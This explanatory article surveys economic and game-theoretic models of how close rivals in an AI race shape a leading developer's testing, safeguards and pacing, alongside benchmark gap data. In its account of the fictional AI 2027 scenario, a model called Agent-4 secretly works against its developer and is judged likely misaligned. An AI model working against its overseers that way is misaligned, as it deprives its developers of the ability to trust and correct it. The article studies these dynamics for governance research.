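# How second-place developers in an AI race influence the safety conduct of leading developers

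## Leaders, followers and what counts as safety conduct

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They largely decide for themselves how careful to be, including how long to test a new model, what protections to put around it and whether to hold it back. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how companies and states should manage AI, have long suspected that competition affects how careful developers are. Would the leading developer act differently if the developers trailing it were weaker, stronger or more careful?

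People give roughly four answers to how a second-place developer affects the leader's safety conduct. Some think a close rival makes the leader cut corners. Others think the effect depends on how close the rival is and how bad each side thinks the other's victory would be. Some hope a careful rival can raise the leader's standards. Others suspect that leaders go at their own pace whatever their rivals do, and exaggerate the competition to justify it. Nobody can observe the same company both with and without its competitors, so all four answers rest on indirect evidence.

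### Terms

The leader is the developer with the most capable systems at a given time, whether or not it has released them. A follower is any developer behind the leader that is trying to catch up, and the second-place developer is the follower closest to the leader. The lead, or gap, is the distance between leader and follower, measured either in capability or in the months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses much the same terms in an economic model of two AI firms, where the gap is the difference between the firms' capabilities.

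Safety conduct is what a developer does about risk. Outsiders can see some kinds of safety conduct much better than others.

Outsiders can't easily judge safety conduct by how long a developer tests a model before release. They often know only the release date, and a shorter test is not always worse, because automated testing gets faster. Safeguards at release are easier to check. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but had added guardrails, and it passed some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, observed these handoffs on 2% of the tasks in one benchmark, while Anthropic reported them in fewer than 5% of sessions.

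Published reports are also evidence of a developer's safety conduct. OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. This is a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. After such an announcement, outsiders can compare the safeguards the developer applied with the ones it promised. A delayed or cancelled release is stronger evidence of care because it costs the company money, but the explanation usually comes from the company, which may also have commercial reasons for the decision.

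Pacing is the hardest part to observe because it happens inside the company. It means deliberately developing more slowly than one could, so that safety work can keep up. Release frequency is a poor measure of it. Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, but according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the newest scored only one point above Gemini 4 Carbon, and its main attraction was its lower running cost.

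The last kind of safety conduct is a joint commitment. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", and Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. So far they have only expressed willingness, and this doesn't count as safety conduct until a developer slows down or signs something that would oblige it to.

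These behaviours can change in different directions. A leader under pressure might shorten its testing and add safeguards in the same month, or publish a more candid report about a model it should not have released. So anyone who claims that rivals make the leader "less safe" needs to specify which behaviour they mean.

### The field in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are in front. Artificial Analysis ranks models on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page lists Anthropic's newest model at 65 points, the highest of 74 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is three points behind, based on the five-point gain over its predecessor reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini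 4 Neon is one point behind Astra.

Meta and Musk's company xAI, which Artificial Analysis now lists as SpaceXAI, come next. Both reached the leading group in July 2026, when six developers had a model above 50 points, up from two in early June (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). They match the leaders on some tasks. In October, xAI's newer model, Grok 4.7, and Meta's, Muse Wonder, beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of long office tasks in the same week that Carbon took first place overall (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

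The main Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, mostly publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They have far less computing power than the leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. The newsletter discusses whether such companies can make up the difference by hiring well and by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

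The French company Mistral has the best model from outside the United States and China. Mistral announced Large 4 in October 2026 and describes it as competitive with the strongest open models in the world. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that Large 4 scored 38 on the version of the index then in use, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

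| Developer | Model | Score | Points behind the leader at the time | Date and index version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | – | November 2026, version 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 3 | November 2026, version 5 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 4 | November 2026, version 5 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 12 | October 2026, version 5 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 | 32 | 26 | October 2026, version 5 |
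| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 54 | 6 | July 2026, older version |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 9 | July 2026, older version |

The July scores are not comparable with the later ones, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in between.

### Measuring the gap

The measured gap between developers depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index on October 27, the gap between the best model overall and the best model from an open-weight developer grew from 3 points to 12. Counting only models whose weights were already available for download, the gap was 26 points. The new version relies more on private test questions, which developers cannot prepare for, and that may explain part of the increase. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them to public benchmarks more aggressively than other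 developers do. Which model ranks first also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark built around fields such as chip design, finance and biology.

For a company deciding whether to test for three more weeks, a gap measured in months is more useful than one measured in benchmark points. The usual method, as *How far behind are open models?* describes it, is to pick several score levels on a benchmark and note when open and closed models first reached each one. If a closed model first scored 60% in January and an open model first did so in May, the lag at that level is four months.

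Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. If that relation still holds, the best closed models can complete tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models can.

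Other lags are longer. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites an Epoch estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the open-weight lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. The cyber lag matters for safety conduct because it is roughly how long a leader can restrict hacking skills before someone else publishes a model with similar skills, which nobody can then recall. Epoch's researchers have already used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that were published but not yet distributed into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack.

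All these measurements contain error, and near the top the error is larger than the differences between models. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The data behind another Epoch analysis reverses the order, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Fable 5 at 161.0. Both have uncertainty ranges from about 158 to about 170. Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody retests it.

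Unreleased models are a bigger problem. A lag in months normally runs from one release to another, so a developer that finishes a model and then tests it for three months looks three months further behind than it is. Outsiders can't tell whether it was cautious or slow. Partial releases make the lag even harder to measure, as when Google at first gave Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. Fudenberg and Koh treat hidden capability as a strategic matter as well as a measurement problem, because a firm whose progress stays secret for a while can build up a larger lead before its rival can respond. The leader therefore reacts to its own estimate of what its rivals have in-house, which could be badly wrong in either direction.

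### How places change

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for much more than three months, so a company now has to regain the lead every few months to remain the leader.

Anthropic's record is the clearest example. Its Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on Epoch's index in mid-2024, but the company did not lead again until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to ProPakistani's report on Epoch's figures. For those two years it was a follower, often a close one. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists that model as second of 148 when it entered in November 2025 and later as 65th of 248. After June 2026 the order at the top became unstable. On Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5 stayed first through mid-July while its lead shrank from four points to one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first on October 27, Google's Gemini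 4 Carbon was first on October 28, and by late November Anthropic led again with Fable 5.2.

The same company, with the same managers and written policies, appears as both a leader and a follower, which complicates any test of how followers influence leaders. This overlap also matters for Anthropic's case for competing, which is partly that a careful company near the front can change how the others behave.

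### Why a race can reduce safety at all

Competition can make developers less careful, even though a disaster would hurt all of them, including the one that caused it. This is because the reward for being ahead goes mainly to the leader, while the risk falls on everybody. Fudenberg and Koh build their model on this difference. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both.

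Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm and its rival are each worth 100, and that a disaster would wipe out both and cost the rest of society 10,000. Another month of testing would lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 1 to the firm, 1 to its rival and 100 to everyone else. With no rival, the delay would cost the firm perhaps 0.5 because its customers would wait, so it would test. With a rival ready to take those customers, the delay would cost it 5, so it would release now, even though the extra testing would be worth 102 in total.

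The firm in that example skipped the month of testing for two reasons. It counted only its own share of the danger, which it would do with or without competitors, and the rival raised its loss from waiting from 0.5 to 5. Only the second reason is the follower's influence, and that influence can also favour testing. If the rival also stops to test for a month, the firm's loss falls back towards 0.5. A larger danger would change the result too. If the month of testing had cut the risk by ten percentage points, it would have been worth 10 to the firm, which would then have tested out of self-interest even with the rival. Much of the formal work on AI races is about when self-interest is enough to make a developer take such precautions.

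In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most capable system, whoever owns it, exceeds what safety research can handle, so a leader that pauses limits the danger only until a follower passes it. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) presents this problem as fiction. It takes an earlier scenario with one dominant American company and adds two domestic rivals a month behind. All three press on because any company that slows down loses to the other two. The story is not evidence of how real companies behave, but many people in the field have something like it in mind when they worry about close followers.

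### Channels of influence

A follower can affect the leader in several ways besides taking its sales. It can put pressure on the leader's timing, as in the example above, because the leader may lose more from each week of delay when the follower is close behind. It can also set an example by adopting a safeguard or publishing a test result, which can lead customers, staff or regulators to ask why the leader has not done the same. It can make capabilities the leader has restricted widely available through copying and open release, which weakens the leader's reason for restricting them. It can lobby to help bring in or block rules that bind the leader, and the leader can cite the follower in its own lobbying. Finally, it can offer to slow down if the leader does, or refuse to, and so determine whether the leader's restraint would achieve anything.

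## The view that a close rival makes the leader less careful

People who think a close rival makes the leader less careful usually start from the fact that testing, safeguards and delays take time or computing power, which a leader can use freely only while it stays ahead. A developer with a one-year lead can investigate a worrying test result for six months and still release first, but with a one-month lead it would come second. Even a cautious leader with a cautious follower has less room for safety work when the gap is small.

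Some people inside the leading companies describe their situation this way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives can make AI's dangers worse. He adds that if companies slowed down together, they could do vital safety work without giving up commercial advantage, which suggests that a company slowing down alone would lose some. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) collects similar statements. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over what he saw as a race between it and OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but said he believed the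 company was trying its best. Hubinger's two statements are compatible on this view, because a well-meaning company in a close race may still move faster than its own staff think safe.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Axios also quotes, made the same argument about countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Such statements are good evidence that insiders feel pressure from rivals, but weaker evidence about how carefully the companies would have behaved without it. Anyone defending a fast pace has a reason to blame the competition. Researchers have used formal models to try to work out how large the effect should be and what it depends on.

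### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first AI, which they assumed would be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, builds its AI first. It then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

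A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the team's enmity. At enmity 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at enmity 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's safety level s, the lead d and the enmity e. Because the follower starts d behind, it can win only by setting its own safety more than d below the leader's. It has two options:

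- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, so the follower can expect (1 − e) × s.
- If it undercuts the leader, it wins with a safety level just below s − d, and that is also what it can expect.

The follower gains by undercutting the leader when s − d > (1 − e) × s, where s is the leader's safety, d is its lead and e is the enmity. This simplifies to s > d/e, so the follower holds back only if the leader's safety is at most d/e. The leader would rather win, so it lowers its safety to that level. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can keep full safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

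Suppose the enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3. The leader can then keep a safety level of 0.6. To win, the follower would have to drop its safety level to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. It can expect the same payoff (half of 0.6) by letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety.

If the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the leader stays at a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win with a level just under 0.5. That is better than the 0.3 it can expect from holding back, so it undercuts the leader. To prevent this, the leader has to drop to 0.2, where the follower can expect 0.1 whether it undercuts or holds back. The chance of disaster doubles from 40% to 80%, although neither team has become more hostile or changed its view of the danger.

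Capabilities are public in this example, so the leader always wins and the follower never builds anything. The follower affects the outcome only through what the leader does to stay ahead. The teams don't have to calculate any of this in advance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that each might lower its safety step by step in response to the other, until neither gains by going further.

### More teams and more information

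When teams know each other's capabilities, only the closest rival limits how careful the leader is. Extra teams still add danger because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be harmful, which they call the "curse of too much information". For an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

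| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rivals' can't tell whether cutting safety would change who wins. If it cuts anyway, it runs the extra risk every time it wins, including the times it would have won without the cut. A team that knows its rival is just ahead can see that a small cut would be enough to win. When teams know only their own capability, the strong ones stay fairly safe and the weak ones take more risks.

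The order of the last two rows depends on the inputs. At full enmity, private knowledge is safer than public knowledge. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. This is because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field.

Real developers know something about each other from benchmarks and releases, but not what their rivals have in-house. If the model is right, public rankings could make the leader less careful by showing it how close the follower is. Secrecy might prevent this, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it can also hinder the trust that teams would need for an agreement.

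### Gan's model of the pace of development

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, studies how fast labs advance rather than what precautions they take. The model fixes each lab's safety research at 5% of its computing power and lets the lab choose how much to spend on capability research. It covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going more slowly gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous capabilities arrive, but it also means more months of exposure to risk.

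In the model, labs race for two reasons. First, they are competing for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning it. Second, each lab considers only its own share of a danger that threatens them all, a problem Gan calls the hazard externality.

Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a lab will accept it. If a common rule set the same pace for every lab, the required reduction would be 0.25% a month, which is the cost of waiting for profits. For one of three racing labs, it is about 8.3%: the same 0.25%, another 0.5% because the lab counts only a third of the danger, and 7.5% because delay lowers its chances of winning the prize.

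| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

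The contest and the hazard externality multiply each other's effects, and neither alone would make labs race nearly as fast as the two do together. The share of the difference attributed to the contest therefore depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, but if the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the difference.

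In Gan's model, each lab races harder as more labs join, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and weighs a smaller share of the danger. Gan compares this with a result by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in whose model splitting the industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The effect on each lab depends partly on the assumption, in Gan's main version, that the industry's total danger stays constant as labs join. If each lab instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

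One lab's restraint achieves little. If a single lab cuts its capability research to the common-rule level, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone, because either of the other two labs could still ruin all three. Those two slow down somewhat because, with one competitor out of contention, each already has better odds and gains less from a further head start. This is milder than the common fear that rivals would rush past a lab that slowed down.

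The open-source result is more surprising, since openness usually seems to help followers catch up. Gan imagines every lab publishing all its capability findings immediately, so that no lab can get ahead and the contest disappears. Each lab's research also advances the whole industry together, so the lab weighs all of the danger against the gain. Labs then slow down to the pace of the common rule. On this account, the leader has no reason to race if a follower can match it instantly, but it still has a head start to protect if the follower is a month behind.

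Today's open-weight releases fall far short of developers sharing their findings as they make them. They are finished models published months after the leaders' own, and the leaders publish much less. Gan points out that any lag in sharing restores some of the competition, that labs could keep some research private, and that the theoretical model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also benefit.

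### How far Gan's numbers rest on assumptions

The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives them as example numbers and stresses its uncertainty. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest therefore accounts for any of that spending that the model's other causes can't explain. If companies hurry partly out of scientific ambition, or because they think the danger is small, the model attributes that haste to the prize.

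How much the contest matters depends heavily on the assumed danger. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest explains 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders of removal, compared with 65% in the main case. If the chance is below about 12%, labs in the model go past the assumed 50% even without a contest, because they are impatient for profits and count only a third of the danger. So a leader that privately puts the risk at 10% might go just as fast without a prize to race for.

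In Gan's model, the racing labs also start level, with equal computing power, and each chooses one research share for the whole period, so none can react as a gap opens or closes. The model therefore supports the claim that competition speeds up an industry more strongly than it supports the claim that a *close* follower does more harm than a distant one. The second claim still depends mostly on the work of Armstrong and colleagues.

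### Two scenarios

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, shows what the pressure might look like inside a company. The leading American developer, OpenBrain, finds signs that its most capable model, Agent-4, is working against it. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to an older model. OpenBrain's leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind. The chief executive later proposes a compromise in which OpenBrain adds safety training and monitoring but continues at almost full speed. The story then splits into a race ending, which the writers found most plausible, and a slowdown ending.

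The follower matters in this story because the evidence is ambiguous, and with a rival close behind, the leader treats uncertainty as a reason to continue. According to the summary of *AI 2027*, the executives and defence officials who make the decision would also lose a lot of power by slowing down, which gives them another reason to continue.

In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. They help to get Agent-4 shut down, though such close competition might be expected to make the outcome worse. After a leaked memo causes a public outcry, the President orders OpenBrain's model and a model from its rival Elaris Labs to test each other. The results are unclear, but the government decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. The President, not OpenBrain, orders the shutdown, and the United States continues with the Elaris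 model.

The scenario's author thinks that close rivals push companies to devote less to safety. AI Futures Project readers see little of this in the story because OpenBrain already devoted only 3% of its computing power to alignment in the original version, which left little to cut. The author also admits to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, which is partly why Elaris succeeds.

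### Does safety cost speed?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every unit of safety sets a team back one unit in the race. If safety didn't set teams back, each would choose full safety however close its rivals were. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that making AI development safer does not necessarily slow progress, and that some policies would reduce risk with little effect on innovation. They are writing about government policy, but the same seems true of some company decisions. Publishing an honest incident report, for example, takes hardly any time away from research.

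Other safety measures do take money or time. The AI Futures Project lists safer but more expensive designs, such as models whose reasoning humans can read, and heavy monitoring of a company's internal AI systems. In its multi-company story, Elaris keeps its model's reasoning readable for a while and falls further behind as a result. The view is therefore most convincing for long tests, expensive monitoring, withheld models and pacing, and much less convincing for disclosure.

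Armstrong and colleagues allow for part of this objection. In their model, the danger falls when differences in capability are large compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety. When capability hardly matters, teams take no precautions. They suggest steering research towards methods where taking risks gains little.

Even when safety is easy to achieve, racing might offset part of the benefit. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety research rises from 5% to 25% of computing power, racing labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54% because the labs use part of the extra safety to go faster. With the same safety research under a common rule, the chance is 4%.

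### Is winning decisive?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race happens once and the first team to finish takes the prize. The AI industry hasn't worked like that so far. Anthropic, for example, lost first place and later regained it. A company that expects another chance next quarter has less reason to take a serious risk to stay ahead this month.

In Gan's contest, a lead improves a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. If a head start counts for half as much, the labs cut their capability research from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If it counts for twice as much, they go as fast as they can, and the chance rises to 81%. These changes are about as large as the effect of removing or adding a competitor, so any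 claim about the danger of close rivals also depends on how much a head start improves the odds of winning.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use this to suggest a remedy. They add to Armstrong and colleagues' model a promise by the winner to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. The promise makes losing matter less, which has the same effect as lowering the enmity. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.1, if both teams pledge half of the prize and value the donations as highly as their own profits, the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The leader can then keep a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. But the teams have to trust the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might by then be powerful enough to break its promise.

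People who worry about close rivals can reply that past changes of leader are a poor guide, because AI now helps to build its successors. Amodei thinks this has been the main cause of much faster progress since about the summer of 2026. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI systems speed up its research 25-fold and DeepCent's only tenfold, so the gap tends to grow. A race like that could have a permanent winner even if earlier ones did not. But a lead that grows by itself also gives the leader more time to spend on safety, if the leader notices the growing lead and is willing to use the time that way.

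In both models, the follower's capability is also independent of the leader's decisions, but in practice followers learn from leaders. The AI Futures Project argues that slower American development would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American AI systems to distil from and less advanced methods to steal. If so, a leader that slows down loses less of its lead than it would in either model, and Bessent's argument against pausing is weaker.

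### Would merging the rivals help?

If close rivals make the leader less careful, an obvious remedy is to have fewer of them. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. Some people go further and propose a single Western project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

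In an essay on that proposal, Davidson and Hadshar doubt that it would reduce racing much. Teams inside a single project could still compete with each other. Regulation could also restrain separate companies, so it may be fairer to compare the single project with several regulated companies than with an unrestrained race. A merger would also remove some useful rivalry, because competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

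They are even less sure how pooling the West's computing power would affect the race with China. It might speed up American development and widen the American lead, which could leave more time to slow down later. But bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas could slow the project, and China might respond by combining its own developers or trying harder to steal the American models. Even with a larger lead, it might also be harder to pause at the crucial moment if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers a plan of this kind, which would take the computing power of the trailing American companies and give it to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The plan is meant to protect America's lead over China, not to let OpenBrain slow down.

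Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that a single project would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. They agree that a bigger lead over China would weaken America's incentive to race, but doubt that merging the Western companies would reliably produce that lead.

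## The view that the effect depends on the gap and on hostility

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller lead never makes the leader more careful. Other researchers doubt that any such rule holds. They think a follower can become less dangerous once it catches up, because a developer only slightly behind has more reason to gamble. On this view, a follower's effect depends on how far behind it is, how much it would mind losing, what the developers know about each other, and whether they can learn from each other's releases.

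### When a follower waits and when it gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a new technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage, such as a military application of AI. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3. In every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level, so a follower can catch up or overtake by luck.

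Each state also decides in every period whether to wait or deploy. At level 1, it can build only a basic version, which it doesn't yet understand well. At level 2, it can deploy either the strongest version it can build or a weaker one that is safer because the state understands it better. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely.

In one numerical example, a state that deploys the strongest version it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If it deploys a version one level weaker, the chance is 1%. A follower at level 1 would therefore run an 11% risk by deploying the basic technology. If it first reached level 2, it could deploy an equally strong version at a 1% risk.

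A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by an amount equal to its enmity, which is between 0 and 1, and winning does not lower it at all. Both states would therefore rather lose than suffer a disaster, but a state that expects to lose may accept some risk of disaster for a chance to win.

Suppose both states are at level 2 and both are waiting. Each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is half the enmity. If one of them deploys the safer version, it has some chance, p, of ending the race in that period, including a 1% chance of ending it with a disaster. Deploying reduces the state's expected loss from waiting by p × enmity/2 but adds an expected loss of 0.01 from disaster, so it deploys if p × enmity is more than 0.02. A follower at level 1 has to take the larger risk, so it deploys only if p × enmity is above a higher threshold.

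The result is that catching up can make the race either safer or more dangerous:

| Follower one level behind | What the follower does | What the leader does | If the follower catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely hostile | Waits until it has mastered the technology | Waits too | There is still no danger |
| Moderately hostile, or with weak technology | Waits | Waits or deploys the safer version | The danger rises |
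| Very hostile, with capable technology | Deploys the basic version at high risk | Deploys the safer version or its strongest one | The danger falls |

Stafford and colleagues compare the AI race to the end of a footrace. Runners who are level are unlikely to cheat if they might be caught, and runners far behind give up. A runner who is only a little behind can still win, but only by cheating.

In this model, greater enmity can partly make up for lower capability, and vice versa, but a follower needs a minimum of both before it will cut corners on safety to catch up. Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would do so in response to a new American weapon, but think Russia might.

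### How the follower changes the leader's decision

A follower that gambles gives the leader a reason to hurry that is missing from Armstrong and colleagues' model. A disaster caused by the follower would harm the leader too, and the leader can prevent it by winning first. So a leader that would otherwise have waited may deploy a riskier version because it thinks its rival is about to take an even bigger risk.

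The leader also has to consider what would happen if the follower caught up. Waiting gives the leader time to master the technology, but it gives the follower time too. If the leader expects both states to deploy only safer versions once they are level, it loses less if the follower catches up, so it is more willing to wait. A follower's likely conduct after catching up can therefore affect the leader while the follower is still behind.

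A follower that starts with no hope of winning passes through the most dangerous stage as it catches up. Outside countries could in principle reduce the danger by helping a hostile follower draw level, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of both and think reducing enmity may be more effective, because in their model doing so never increases the danger.

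The main results still hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, although the leader no longer has to prevent its rival's disaster. They also hold with more than two states. With three states, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one follower if enmity and the follower's capability are both intermediate.

The model is more informative about release decisions than about pacing. It assumes research advances at a fixed rate, so a state can't speed up by moving staff from safety to capability work, as an AI company can. Knowledge also rises in steps, so "one level behind" doesn't correspond to any particular number of months. When several outcomes are possible, Stafford and colleagues study the least dangerous one, but real rivals might coordinate less well.

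### Disagreement about level rivals

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also think the effect depends on circumstances, but they consider evenly matched rivals the most likely to race. In their model, two states can pause work on superintelligence or race towards it, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends mainly on the gap between them and on how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

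When the states are almost level, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be very damaging. With a wide gap, the leader may pause because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway. The follower then sees a small chance to overtake and races. If both states fear a catastrophe enough, both pause, whatever the gap. In some cases, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

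The two models differ on evenly matched rivals because they make different assumptions about safety. Roussel and colleagues, like Armstrong and colleagues, assume that caution always weakens a state's position, and in their model evenly matched rivals have the most to gain from skimping on safety. Stafford and colleagues assume that a follower that catches up has also learned to deploy the same capability more safely. Either assumption could be true of an AI developer. One that catches up through its own research may well understand its systems better than before, but one that copies a rival's model might gain the capability without the understanding.

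In both models, a big enough danger makes states wait, but Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it wouldn't. If one developer's disaster ruins everybody, a developer that waits is as exposed as one that doesn't. The choice between going first and going second then depends only on the prize for going first, not on the size of the disaster, so a greater danger leaves everyone worse off without slowing the race.

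Tan's argument holds only if the disaster is about as likely whether or not a developer waits. That could be true in the last weeks of a winner-takes-all race, when the rival will deploy regardless. It is less plausible earlier, when a delay allows time for safety research and the rival might also wait. Tan recognises this and applies the argument to races already under way, in which coming second is worth almost nothing.

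### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* gives the examples of seatbelts and bicycle helmets, where bolder behaviour usually cancels only part of the benefit. The group thinks competition makes the problem worse in AI, because a company can use a safety improvement to build a more powerful system than its rival's.

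Stafford and colleagues show how this could make a race more dangerous overall. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If the strongest version each state can build has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states wait, and they would deploy only safer versions if the follower caught up. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys a safer version while the follower waits, but both would deploy their strongest versions if the follower caught up. Below about 17%, both deploy their strongest versions in either case.

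A safety advance that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make two patient states reckless and a disaster more likely. Reducing the risk below 16% would make the race safer, because the states would already be deploying their strongest versions.

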